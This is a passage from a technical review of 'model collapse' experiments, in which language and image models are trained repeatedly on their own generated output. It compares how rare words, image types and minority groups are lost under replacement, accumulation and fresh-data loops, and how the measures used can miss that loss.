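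*SIGMA* (2026) describes a longer experiment, with 50 generations. Each training set combined real text with synthetic continuations in fixed proportions, and each generation's training started from the same base model. The researchers gave every generation the same prompts and used a fixed encoder to represent the meaning of each output as a point. The cloud of points shrank slightly but consistently. Six generations may therefore be too few to detect a slow loss in the variety of meaning, at least when every model starts from the same pretrained weights.

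### A loop that became correct and uniform

Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters from scratch in every generation, on 10,000 logic expressions such as "not ( True and False )". The original expressions all evaluated to True. A computer can check whether an expression is well formed and true, which is much harder to do for a sentence. Each model generated 10,000 new expressions at a temperature of 0.8, and the loop ran for 50 generations.

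Under full replacement, about 80% of the first model's expressions were true. By the sixth generation, all the expressions were true, but their diversity was falling steeply. Briesch and colleagues measured diversity as the average number of edits needed to turn one expression into another, adjusted for length. By generation 39, the model produced only one expression.

A control experiment suggests that correctness rose because the loop amplified whichever kind of expression was more common, not because the model was improving itself. When the original expressions were all False, the share of false expressions rose to 100%. Of five runs that started from an equal mix, one quickly became all True and another all False, a third moved slowly towards True, and two stayed balanced for the ten generations of the test. When neither kind was more common at the start, chance seems to have decided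 the outcome, much as in genetic drift.

Sampling error alone is far too slow to explain the collapse. With 10,000 draws per generation, a frequency table takes about 20,000 generations to reach a single item, but this loop took 39. The temperature probably caused much of the difference. In a single choice with a perfect learner, an option that starts half as likely as another is only about 1/640 as likely after ten rounds at a temperature of 0.8. Learning error probably contributed too, but the experiment did not include a run at a temperature of 1, which could have separated the two effects.

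The number of distinct expressions stayed nearly constant for the first ten generations, even though the expressions were already becoming more alike. It then fell to about 400 by generation 15 and to fewer than 10 by generation 21. When the number of possible outputs is enormous, a sample can contain almost no duplicates long after the model's range of outputs has begun to narrow. Counting specific rare items from the original data would be a more sensitive measure of this narrowing.

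The other loops lost diversity more slowly. When a tenth of each dataset was new model output and the rest came from the previous dataset, diversity fell by 68% over 50 generations. When the dataset grew every round, with additions that were 10% fresh real data and 90% synthetic data, diversity fell by 22%. These are mostly single runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Comparisons of decoding rules

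Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) treat decoding as a separate variable in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. They note that stochastic methods, such as top-k, produce less repetitive and more human-like text than deterministic ones, such as beam search and greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token).

Dohmatob and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on Wikipedia text and had it continue test passages at several top-p and temperature settings, for one generation only. They then used a fixed Llama 2 model to measure the perplexity of the generated and human text. The generated text had a narrower tail of high-perplexity passages, but in the OPT-125m loop that tail grew longer. This may be because one round with a capable model mostly removes unlikely text, while errors also build up over nine rounds with a small model.

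Le's OPT-125m loop, described with the word-count proofs, suggests that a pretrained model can lose rare words fairly slowly when the decoding rule doesn't favour likely text. Comparing it with the experiment in *Nature* doesn't show how much faster beam search would remove those words, because the two experiments also use different prompts and share no measure. Repeating Le's word count with beam search and no other changes would show this.

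### Whether facts fail before fluency

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on "knowledge collapse" for the claim that models keep producing grammatical, confident text long after their factual accuracy has begun to fall. If so, a reader could easily miss the damage. The paper's own fine-tuning test found no loss of accuracy from synthetic data. However, the test was small and used synthetic text from a single generation or from hand-written templates, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim for training repeated over more generations.

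*ForTIFAI* (2025) provides more direct evidence from training loops with Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, small models from Meta and Google. At each of six stages, the newest model regenerated all the earlier training data, and the researchers added the same amount of new human text. The share of human text fell from 100% to about 17%. Each model started training from its predecessor's weights.

To test factual recall, the researchers wrote questions about paragraphs in the training data. Each question pairs a context with a true and a false continuation, and the model passes if it gives the true one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. They also used BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, and HellaSwag, which tests whether it can pick a sensible continuation of an everyday scene. With the usual training objective, Llama's scores changed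 as follows:

| Test | Wikipedia text, first stage | Wikipedia text, last stage | Mixed text, first stage | Mixed text, last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 75.1% | 63.3% | 76.3% | 72.1% |
| Everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 58.5% | 45.7% | 63.1% | 52.0% |
| Factual recall, total | 64.0% | 69.2% | 63.6% | 68.7% |

Total recall improved while grammar got worse, the opposite of what the claim would predict. But the total includes facts from newly added human text, which can hide the loss of older ones. For the first portion of the data, which the models regenerated at every stage, recall fell below 75% between the first and second generations. The models therefore lost old facts quickly, but their grammar got worse too. The test measures whether a model recognises a true statement, so a model could pass without ever producing the fact in its own writing.

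The results also suggest that varied training data may protect grammar. Grammar scores fell by about 12 points on Wikipedia text but by only 4 on a mixture of Wikipedia, everyday scenes and school mathematics problems. The mixture differs from Wikipedia in subject, format and difficulty, so the comparison can't show which difference helped.

### Average loss, diversity and named items

The experiments give different impressions of tail loss mainly because they measure different things:

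| Measure | Experiment | Change in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on real text | Shumailov and colleagues, OPT-125m | Perplexity rises by 20 to 28 points without original data |
| Average loss on real text | Dohmatob and colleagues, Llama 2 | Extra synthetic text helps less and less; 2% real text restores much of the benefit |
| Diversity | Guo and colleagues, OPT-350M | Fewer distinct phrases, with little change in the variety of meaning |
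| Diversity | Briesch and colleagues, logic expressions | One expression left by generation 39 |
| Diversity | *SIGMA*, restarts from a base model | Slow contraction over 50 generations |
| Named items | Dohmatob and colleagues, common divisors | New models never exceed the original model's set |
| Named items | *ForTIFAI*, facts from the training text | Recall of the oldest portion falls below 75% within two generations |
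| Named items | Le, OPT-125m | 59% of rare words left after ten generations |

Only Le's experiment follows items selected for their rarity over several generations. The facts in *ForTIFAI* come from ordinary paragraphs, and some of the missing divisors are common. The largest effects in the table come from average loss and from a tiny model trained from scratch. In the one direct count of rare words in a pretrained model, these words disappeared more slowly than sampling theory predicts. But Le sampled faithfully from the model, while most of the other loops favoured likely text, so 59% may be optimistic for text produced under common decoding settings.

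## Experiments with image models trained on their own pictures

Most of the language models in the previous section started every generation from weights trained on human text. In most of the image experiments below, researchers trained each model from scratch, so real pictures reach a later generation only if the researchers put them in its training set. Tail loss is harder to count in pictures than in words because two pictures are almost never identical. Researchers therefore rely on classifiers and distances between pictures, which together still miss some losses.

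### Handwritten digits that merge

A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a few numbers (its latent code), and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from that code. Training keeps the distribution of codes close to a standard Gaussian, so the decoder can make new pictures from random Gaussian draws.

In a 2023 preprint, Shumailov and colleagues trained such a model on handwritten digits and ran a replacement loop. The first model's digits were recognisable, but they grew more alike over the generations, and by generation 20 the pictures looked like blends of all the digits. When the researchers passed later pictures through the first model's encoder, the codes fell closer and closer to the centre of the Gaussian, and the outlying codes disappeared.

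Tail loss would produce this pattern, but so would blurring. The centre lies between the regions for different digits, so a smudge that could be any digit may land there. Variational autoencoders are prone to blurring because an average of several plausible pictures has a low error on each pixel. Unlike tail loss, which removes pictures, blurring adds pictures that the original data never contained. Both probably occur in the digit loop, but the codes don't distinguish them.

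### Faces and digits under biased sampling

Alemohammad and colleagues ran their loops with stronger models. They trained StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, on 70,000 photographs of faces, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, and a diffusion model on 60,000 handwritten digits. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. It generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in steps, 500 in this case. In the fully synthetic loop, each model after the first trained on the same number of pictures as the first, all generated by the model just before it.

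With faithful sampling, precision and recall both fell steadily over five generations. The faces developed a cross-hatched texture that grew stronger with each generation, and the digits were illegible by generation 10. In a two-dimensional map of the digit pictures, the ten clusters drifted away from those of the real digits and merged into one.

Alemohammad and colleagues attribute this decline to the finite size of each training set. That can't be the whole explanation, because random sampling would not favour one particular texture. They also suggest that the hatching may come from the network's architecture, in which case a larger sample would not remove it.

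Under biased sampling, with the bias λ set to 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits, precision rose, but recall fell faster than under faithful sampling. For StyleGAN2, biased sampling moves the random input closer to the average input, which gives more typical faces. For the diffusion model, it uses classifier-free guidance, in which the model makes predictions with and without the digit's label at each step, then exaggerates the difference by a factor w. The bias on the common scale is λ = 1/(1 + w), so λ = 0.5 corresponds to w = 1.

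Image quality can hold steady while variety falls because a generator gives a low probability both to a badly drawn seven and to a well-drawn seven in an unusual style, and biased sampling discards both. The next model is therefore trained on fewer of its predecessor's mistakes, which keeps errors from building up, but also on fewer unusual sevens.

Precision and recall measure these effects separately. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall inside the neighbourhood of at least one real picture, where each neighbourhood extends to that picture's fifth-nearest real neighbour. Recall is computed the same way, with the real and generated pictures swapped. If a generator makes only one version of each digit, perfectly drawn and with barely visible variations, every picture is close to a real one, so precision is near 100%. But the generated pictures are so close to one another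 that their neighbourhoods contain almost no real digits, so recall is near zero. The digit loop at λ = 0.8 came close to this state by generation 10, although a count by class would still have found all ten digits.

Total variance can also miss such a loss. If 25 clusters of points sit on a five-by-five grid and only the four corner clusters survive, the variance between clusters doubles. In a further simulation, Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly fitted a Gaussian mixture to 25 clusters, and the clusters disappeared gradually over 2,000 generations. Recall tracked the disappearance more smoothly than the variance of the whole dataset did.

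### Real data in the image loops

The synthetic augmentation loop for faces was an accumulation loop: every model trained on the original 70,000 photographs plus the output of all earlier models. With faithful sampling, precision and recall still fell over six generations, though more slowly than without the photographs. The digit loops showed the same trade-off as before on a smaller scale, in that quality could rise while recall fell under biased sampling. The recall axis for digits runs from 0 to 1 in the plot of the fully synthetic loop, but only from 0.88 to 0.96 in the plot of the loop that kept the real digits.

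Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that including a fixed set of real images in the training data only delays the decline. Six generations of face images are too few to establish this, because a decline that later levels off can at first look the same as one that continues.

In the fresh data loop experiment on digits, each model after the first trained on 2,000 new real pictures and 2,000 synthetic ones. These later models settled at about the same Fréchet inception distance (FID) from the real data whether the first model had trained on 2,000 or 3,000 pictures. FID takes numerical features of each picture from a recognition network, fits one Gaussian to the real features and another to the generated ones, and measures the Wasserstein-2 distance between the two. A small group of pictures has little influence on either Gaussian, so a stable FID is weak evidence that rare digits survived.

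A later experiment shows that guidance can improve FID while reducing variety within a class. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, trained diffusion models on handwritten digits, with each training set drawn from the real pictures and all the synthetic ones so far. After eight rounds, FID (lower is better) was 74.4 without guidance and 66.2 with it, even though the guided pictures within each class had soon become nearly identical.

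### Diffusion models that start to copy

Shi and colleagues also report that diffusion models in a replacement loop went from generating new pictures that resembled their training set to reproducing pictures they had memorised from it. Diffusion models typically memorise their training set when it is too small, but in the loop this happened even though the number of training pictures stayed the same.

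The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and started separate loops from 1,024 to 32,768 real pictures. They measured copying with a generalisation score, the average distance from each generated picture to the nearest picture in the training set:

$$\text{GS} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x \in G}\; \min_{z \in D}\; \text{dist}(x, z),$$

where D is the training set and G the set of generated pictures. A low score means that the outputs are close to training pictures. The score fell almost exponentially over the rounds, more slowly for larger datasets. With 1,024 pictures, the model was already memorising in the first round. With 32,768, early models produced new pictures, and after several rounds the models could only copy.

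Shi and colleagues trace the change to falling entropy, a measure of how spread out the training pictures are. They estimate it from the distance between each picture and its nearest neighbour in the same set. Across rounds and dataset sizes, entropy correlated with the logarithm of the generalisation score at 0.91.

This correlation is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because both quantities depend on nearest-neighbour distances. If the training pictures are close together, even a model that has learned their distribution perfectly will produce pictures close to them without copying any, and the score will fall. Comparing the outputs with unseen pictures from the previous model would distinguish copying from this effect. The printed pairs of outputs and training pictures, which become almost indistinguishable, are stronger evidence of copying. The researchers do not settle why entropy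 falls, but list finite data, training and sampling errors, and model bias as possible causes.

When an image model copies its training pictures, the loop behaves much like the word-count model. If the model only reproduces those pictures at random, each one behaves like a word that occurs once, so only about 16% of the originals, or about 5,200 out of 32,768, still have copies in the set after ten rounds. A type of picture that started as 1% of the set would still make up about 1% on average, but all of its pictures would be copies of about 52 originals.

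A loop of this kind would fill up with tight clusters of near-duplicates scattered over much of the original range. Shi and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they projected the pictures onto two dimensions. By round 21 the pictures had formed many small clusters, but the overall range they covered had changed little. Variance was therefore a poor predictor of copying. The projection does not establish that the tails survived, because it can hide losses in the other dimensions.

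The score also fell when the researchers sampled a fixed number of pictures from an accumulating pool of real and synthetic data. They ran fewer than ten rounds of this version and say they cannot tell whether the score would level off. Selecting pictures that lie far apart slowed the decline.

### Minority groups

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied how recursive training affects groups of people that are under-represented in a dataset. They first trained three models on the original data: a generator, a classifier that labels each picture, and a classifier that assigns it to a demographic group. These models stand in for the original distribution and can supply any number of annotated pictures.

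One loop passes on only labels. Every classifier in the chain trains on pictures from the original generator but takes its labels from the classifier before it, so labelling mistakes accumulate while the pictures stay the same. Another loop passes on pictures, with each generator training at least partly on its predecessor's output. The researchers can also add real data, resampled to match the previous classifier's predictions. If that classifier often gives a group the negative label, the next real sample contains a similarly high share of negative examples from that group. The resampling represents people who leave a service because it works badly for them.

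Wyllie and colleagues report that chains of generators eventually converge to the majority. Their main example combined the picture loop with the label loop on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Accuracy fell by 15%, and the minority group disappeared. Groups also lost representation in datasets that were unbiased at the start.

Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such a disappearance. By the survival formula for word counts, a group with 1,000 pictures in each training set has practically no chance of vanishing within a hundred rounds. A bias that recurs in every generation is a better explanation. For example, the generator might draw minority faces less often or less recognisably than majority ones.

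The CelebA figures are limited evidence of tail loss because they come from two loops running together, so they don't show how much of the loss the generators caused. The minority count also depends on a classifier trained on the original faces. As faces degrade, the classifier may assign unclear ones to the majority, so the minority can disappear from the count somewhat before it disappears from the pictures. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models, where demographic disparities grew even while average performance, measured by perplexity, improved.

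### A rare category that keeps its size and loses its core

Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which the bag category kept its size while typical bags dwindled. They used Fashion-MNIST pictures, with many T-shirts and few bags. Each training set had only 128 pictures, some of them fresh real ones and the rest generated by the previous model. After the first model, the researchers retrained the generator for six rounds, without labels showing which pictures were bags.

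They measured the bags in two ways. The category is every picture that a fixed classifier labels as a bag. The core is the subset that the classifier labels with at least the median confidence it has for real bags. When bags make up 20% of the real data, the core makes up about 10%.

In the run described earlier, bags started at 20%, and each training set combined 72 fresh real pictures with 56 synthetic ones. The researchers added random noise to the latent codes of the synthetic pictures before reusing them. After six rounds, the core kept 57.4% of its reference share with the noise and 81.9% without it.

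The noise moves pictures in every direction, so its effect on a region depends on what surrounds it. T-shirts outnumber bags four to one. If noise gives every picture the same chance ℓ of crossing the boundary between the two, a bag share of q becomes, on average,

$$q + \ell\,(1 - 2q).$$

With q = 20% and ℓ = 5%, the share rises to 23%, because more T-shirts enter the category than bags leave it. The core, by contrast, loses far more pictures than it gains, because it is a small region where pictures are packed more densely than in its surroundings.

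Zhang and colleagues measured both movements in the 56 synthetic pictures. On average, noise raised the share labelled as bags from 21.8% to 24.0% and cut the share in the core from 6.5% to 2.8%. In each round, between 67% and 76% of the pictures in the core left it.

Fresh real data prevented a much larger loss. The 72 real pictures contribute about seven core bags to each training set, and the noisy synthetic pictures add fewer than two. The core makes up about 6.8% of the training set but 5.7% of the final model's output, so fitting the model probably removes some of the core as well.

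A starting share of 20% is high for a tail. The researchers also tested bags at starting shares of 1.25% to 12.5%, without added noise and with 16 to 76 fresh real pictures per round. At 1.25%, even a set of 128 real pictures has a 20% chance of containing no bag. The researchers counted a run as a failure if the core ended below half its reference share. The risk of failure was above 20% in 15 of the 16 settings. These settings are better evidence of tail loss than the noisy example because the category was rarer and no added noise had scattered it.

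The type of model also mattered. The main generator combined a variational autoencoder with a second model that learned the distribution of the autoencoder's latent codes. When the researchers used a plain variational autoencoder instead, with 40 fresh real pictures per round, at least 99.5% of runs failed. This makes it more likely that the digits in the 2023 preprint merged largely because of weaknesses in that type of model.

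### Forecasting the risk from single generations

It takes hundreds of six-round runs to estimate a failure risk directly for each combination of real-data share, rarity and noise. Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this work by splitting each round into a part they can calculate and a part they must measure.

The calculated part is the number of rare examples in the next training set. If it contains m real pictures and s synthetic ones, real pictures are bags with probability r, and the previous model produces bags with probability q, then

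$$K_{\text{next}} \sim \text{Binomial}(m, r) + \text{Binomial}(s, q).$$

If noise alters all the synthetic pictures, q becomes the share of bags among the altered pictures. If it alters only some, those pictures get a separate binomial term.

The measured part is the model's response to that number. The researchers assemble many training sets with a given count of rare examples, train one model on each, and record how often it produces rare and core outputs. Combining the two parts gives a table P of the probabilities of moving from one count to another in a single round. The risk after six rounds is then

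$$R = \mu\, P_0 P_1 \cdots P_5\, h.$$

Here μ gives the probabilities of the possible counts in the first training set, and h gives the chance that a model trained on each final count fails. The formula is exact if each P describes the models at its own round. As a shortcut, the method uses the same measured responses for the later rounds. It still needs some short recursive runs to supply realistic synthetic pictures, so "single-generation" describes only the fits used for the forecast.

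For the 16 settings without noise, the average error was 3.35 percentage points. The limited number of test runs would by itself cause an error of about 2.77 points. The researchers fixed their forecasts before running the tests, which rules out adjusting them to the results. For bags at 20%, where they also tracked the number of core pictures, they compared the forecast with a simpler rule that assumes each model copies the proportions in its training set:

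| Noise | Fresh real pictures out of 128 | Runs that failed | Forecast | Copying rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 42.2% | 35.0% | 21.7% |
| None | 72 | 8.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| Added | 72 | 35.4% | 34.6% | 21.0% |
| Added | 112 | 7.8% | 10.3% | 4.7% |

The copying rule underestimates the risk every time, because real models don't reproduce their training proportions exactly. But a developer with a 20% risk limit would have made the same decision with either method in all four cases, so these pictures don't test whether the full forecast improves practical decisions.

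The forecast fails when models change over the rounds in a way that the counts don't capture. Zhang and colleagues tested ten kinds of generative model on two-dimensional points with a common and a rare cluster. The forecast's average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points for nine of them. The tenth, a diffusion model with the standard DDIM sampler, which removes noise by a fixed rule without adding fresh randomness, had an average error of 16.4 points. Its stray points accumulated from round to round and made up 47% of the outputs on the rare side by round six, so a training set with five rare points in round six was unlike one with five in round one. Stopping the sampler early reduced the error to 4.9 points.

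The measured responses also apply only to the noise the researchers used when measuring them. Using the noise-free responses for the third row of the table would have given a risk of 8.8% instead of 34.6%. The total amount of noise doesn't determine the risk on its own. In one two-dimensional test, adding noise to every synthetic point led to failure in 26% of runs. Doubling the size of the noise but applying it to only a quarter of the points, which keeps the overall variance the same, led to failure in 52%. Moving the clusters further apart reversed this order for two kinds of model.

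The number of rare points can also be too coarse a measure for forecasting. When clusters were widely separated, forecasts that tracked only this number were off by up to 8.1 percentage points. Tracking how many of the rare points lay in the core and in its centre reduced the largest error to 3.1 percentage points.

### Small datasets, few rounds and classifier labels

A type that makes up 1% of pictures has a 28% chance of being absent from a random set of 128, but it appears about 700 times in a set of 70,000. The bag experiment therefore exaggerates how quickly sampling error would remove that type from a large dataset. Shi and colleagues likewise found that larger datasets delayed copying. A large dataset protects less against errors that the model introduces, and the hatched faces appeared even with 70,000 pictures per generation.

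Runs of five or six rounds are long enough to show that variety has begun to fall, but they rarely show whether it will stop falling. That question matters most for loops that keep or add real data.

A classifier must put every picture into one of its categories, however distorted the picture is, so it may count a smeared T-shirt as a bag. Zhang and colleagues include a picture in the core only if the classifier is highly confident, which excludes many such pictures but also real bags of unusual shape. The core therefore tracks the typical members of a rare category, and what happens to its unusual members remains unknown.

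Distance measures can also miss tail loss, since they usually compare features from a trained network. For handwritten digits, Alemohammad and colleagues calculated FID with a digit-recognition network. Such a network learns to ignore differences in handwriting that don't change the digit, so a rare style could vanish with little effect on the score.

None of these experiments tracked a long list of individually rare features the way Le tracked rare words. CelebA would allow a closer equivalent because its photographs are labeled for details such as glasses and hats. Researchers could count how many of the rarer combinations of these details survive each round, although they would need a classifier or human judges to find them in the generated faces.

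## Tests that keep, add or filter data between generations

Tail loss was most severe in loops where the later models were trained on no original data. Developers can change these loops by keeping the old data, adding real data or filtering the synthetic data before training on it. Keeping old data works well against random errors but less well against errors that go in the same direction every generation. A filter based on poor information adds an error of this second kind.

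### A bounded error in linear regression

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacement and accumulation mathematically in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. The original dataset has T points, and their labels contain random noise with variance σ². Each fitted model labels the same inputs again, with fresh noise, to produce the next batch. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had already derived the expected test error of the nth model under replacement, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues added the result for accumulation:

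$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \cdot \frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

Under replacement, each model keeps all the error of the previous model and adds the noise of one new batch. Under accumulation, batch i makes up 1/i of the data when it is added, so it shifts the fitted weights 1/i as much as it would under replacement and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum of 1/i² never exceeds π²/6, so the total squared error stays below about 1.65 times the error from a single batch under replacement.

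With 100 points, ten inputs and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 0.11. After 100 generations, the error is 11.2 under replacement and 0.18 under accumulation. The larger dataset alone does not produce this difference. If each model trains on as many points as the accumulated pool would hold, but all from its predecessor's output, the error grows with the logarithm of the number of generations and reaches 0.58.

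The regression result measures average error. The tail of the input distribution cannot be lost in this setup, because every generation uses the original inputs and only the labels are synthetic.

### Text, molecules and faces

For text, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment are synthetic. Each model generated a new dataset as large as the original. The table gives the test loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity:

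| Model | First model | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement | Tenth, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| The same, a fifth of the data | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 3.72 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

A loss of 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6, and a loss of 9.85 to about 19,000. When the fully synthetic datasets grew to the same size as the accumulated ones, the fourth GPT-2 model still had a loss of 2.18, so keeping the old data mattered more than increasing the amount of data.

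The small improvement under accumulation probably comes from longer training. Each model made one pass through its data, so a larger pool meant more training steps. On a fifth of the data, accumulation lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, but three passes through the original stories alone lowered it to 1.99.

These losses are almost uninformative about rare stories. Suppose a model perfectly learns a pool of four equal batches, one of which is original. It then gives every real story at least a quarter of its original probability, however poor the other batches are, so the loss over a whole story rises by at most log 4, or 1.39. That is 0.007 per token in a story of 200 tokens. A rare kind of story could therefore become four times rarer in the output without visibly changing the test loss. This may be why the loss under accumulation hardly differs between the two temperatures, although a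 temperature of 0.3 strongly suppresses unlikely text.

The researchers trained a diffusion model on 40,000 three-dimensional structures of drug-like molecules and ran eight generations. Test loss stayed roughly constant under accumulation. Under replacement, it rose sharply in the first synthetic generation but little after that, rather than growing steadily as in the regression formula.

The face experiment, which used variational autoencoders, is more informative about tails because the researchers inspected the pictures. Under replacement, the models ended up producing a single kind of face. Under accumulation, they kept the main variation but no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. Yet the same accumulation model accurately reproduced glasses and hats when given real photographs. The researchers suggest that these details now occupy a smaller part of the latent space, so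 random draws seldom land there. A test based on reconstruction would therefore not detect that the model had nearly stopped generating these rare features.

### A rare item in a growing pool

The 1/i² argument also applies to word counts. Let p be a word's true frequency, n the size of every batch and $q_k$ the word's share of the pool once the pool holds k batches. A frequency table fitted to the previous pool generates batch k. If the word's share of that batch is $b_k$, then

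$$q_k = q_{k-1} + \frac{b_k - q_{k-1}}{k}.$$

On average $b_k$ equals $q_{k-1}$, and its variance around that value is about p(1 − p)/n. Division by k shrinks this to p(1 − p)/(nk²), so the total variance satisfies

$$\text{Var}(q_k) \le \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots + \frac{1}{k^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The variance stays below 1.64 times that of the first sample, however long the loop runs. For "heron", with a frequency of 0.005 in batches of a thousand words, the standard deviation is 0.0022 in the first corpus and never exceeds 0.0029. When each new corpus replaces the last, it reaches 0.0070 after ten generations.

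Under accumulation, a word that occurs once in the first sample never leaves the pool, whereas under replacement about 84% of such words are gone after ten generations. A word with a share of one in a thousand still has about a 37% chance of being missing from any single batch, but a later batch can contain it again. Accumulation does not recover words that the first sample missed.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, prove a matching result for a Gaussian. With n points per batch, the expected variance under accumulation tends to

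$$\sigma_0^2 \cdot \frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}},$$

which is 98.4% of the original for n = 100 and 84% for n = 10. An expected variance can mislead, since under replacement it stays constant while the typical run collapses. But here the typical run is safe too. Each batch disturbs the logarithm of the variance by a random amount whose own variance is about 2/(nk²). With n = 100, the final standard deviation is therefore usually within about 9% of the original. An error of that size can cut the probability beyond three standard deviations by nearly two-thirds or double it, but most of the error comes from the first 100 real points and would occur without a loop.

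### Errors that repeat

Accumulation offers much weaker protection when every generation errs in the same direction. If truncated decoding never produces "heron", its original occurrences stay in the pool but their share falls as 1/k. A milder bias has a milder effect. Suppose that each new batch contains the word at a fraction r of its share of the pool. Then, on average,

$$q_k = q_{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{1-r}{k}\right),$$

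so the share falls roughly as $k^{-(1-r)}$. Random errors add amounts proportional to 1/k², which have a finite sum. A repeated bias lowers the logarithm of the share by amounts proportional to 1/k, and their sum grows without limit, though slowly.

Fresh real data sets a floor under the loss. If a fraction π of every training set is new real data and the rest comes from the previous model, the share settles at

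$$q = \frac{\pi p}{1 - (1-\pi)\,r}.$$

The table compares the remaining share of a rare word, as a percentage of its original share:

| Fraction r that each model passes on | Replacement, dataset 10 | Accumulation, 10 batches | Accumulation, 100 batches | 10% fresh real data, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (faithful sampling) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 39% | 82% | 66% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 35% | 11% | 18% |
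| 0 (never generated) | 0% | 10% | 1% | 10% |

Accumulation is better than 10% fresh data for about the first 900 batches with a mild bias, but for only the first ten with a hard cutoff. Fresh data can also restore a word that the first sample missed, but it adds more noise. With faithful sampling, the long-run variance of a word's share is about 5.3 times that of the first sample with 10% fresh data, compared with 1.64 times under accumulation.

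A repeated error can also create false tails. Kazdan and colleagues tested kernel density estimates, the sums of small bumps described earlier, on four standard artificial datasets. Accumulation kept the test loss stable and sometimes improved it, because synthetic points filled gaps between the real ones. But with the simplest choice of bump width, the loss could still diverge very slowly, because the added variance is proportional to the same sum of 1/k. Under replacement, a fixed width of 0.2 adds 0.04 to the variance per generation, or about 4 in total by the hundredth dataset. Under accumulation, the kth dataset adds 0.04/k, for a total of about 0.17. Narrowing the bumps as the pool grows avoids the problem.

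How far these results extend beyond simple models depends on the estimator. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, study maximum likelihood estimation when synthetic data accumulate alongside the original data. Under assumptions close to the standard ones for proving that maximum likelihood works, they show that a model can avoid collapse even as the real share of the data goes to zero. They also construct cases outside those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly, even though the original data stay in the training set. Such cases can occur even when the estimator is consistent, meaning that it converges to the truth as the amount of real data grows without limit.

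A pool can also receive new real data along with the synthetic data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives an exact condition under which repeated Gaussian estimation then converges to the truth. It also finds that convergence can become arbitrarily slow once more than half of each new batch is synthetic. The recursion above helps to explain this threshold. If a fraction a of each batch is synthetic, an early error shrinks as $k^{-(1-a)}$, while fresh sampling noise averages out as $k^{-1/2}$. When a exceeds 1/2, the early error shrinks more slowly than the noise. With 90% synthetic data, halving the early error takes about 1,000 times as many batches, and a word missing from the first corpus regains, on average, only about a third of its true share after 100 batches.

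### Reusing the same real data

Collecting fresh data may be impossible, so Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, asked whether reusing one real dataset is enough. In their loop, each generation trains on all the real data plus λ synthetic examples per real one, drawn from the latest model, and starts from that model's weights. They prove that the loop is stable if

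$$\lambda\left(1 + \frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right) < \frac12.$$

Here ε is the distance between the real distribution and the best model in the family, α measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from that best model, and L limits how much this sharpness depends on the data. If the family can represent the real distribution exactly, ε is zero and the condition becomes λ < 1/2, so more than two-thirds of the training data must be real. The paper's conclusion gives the threshold as 1, but the theorem requires 1/2.

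The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, suppose a model estimates the mean of a Gaussian from unlimited data, with λ synthetic points per real one. Each new estimate averages the true mean, with weight 1, and the previous estimate, with weight λ. Each round therefore multiplies the error by λ/(1 + λ), which is below 1 for any finite λ, so the loop converges. With 99 synthetic points per real one, it removes only 1% of the error per round.

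Stability here means that a model that starts near the best fit returns to it. If the best fit already merges a rare cluster into a common one, the loop will preserve that mistake. The proof also assumes sampling from the model's unmodified distribution, so truncated decoding would change where the loop converges. Reusing a finite real dataset also cannot bring back a rare type that the dataset never contained.

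Bertrand and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and on 70,000 small photographs of faces. A diffusion model on CIFAR-10 remained stable for every λ up to 1. On faces it was stable for λ below about 0.5, but FID could diverge at larger values. Over the rounds, the diffusion models' recall rose and their precision fell, the reverse of what tail loss would produce. For a flow model on CIFAR-10, recall fell and precision rose. The models kept training on the real pictures in every round, so part of the change may come from extra training rather than the synthetic data.

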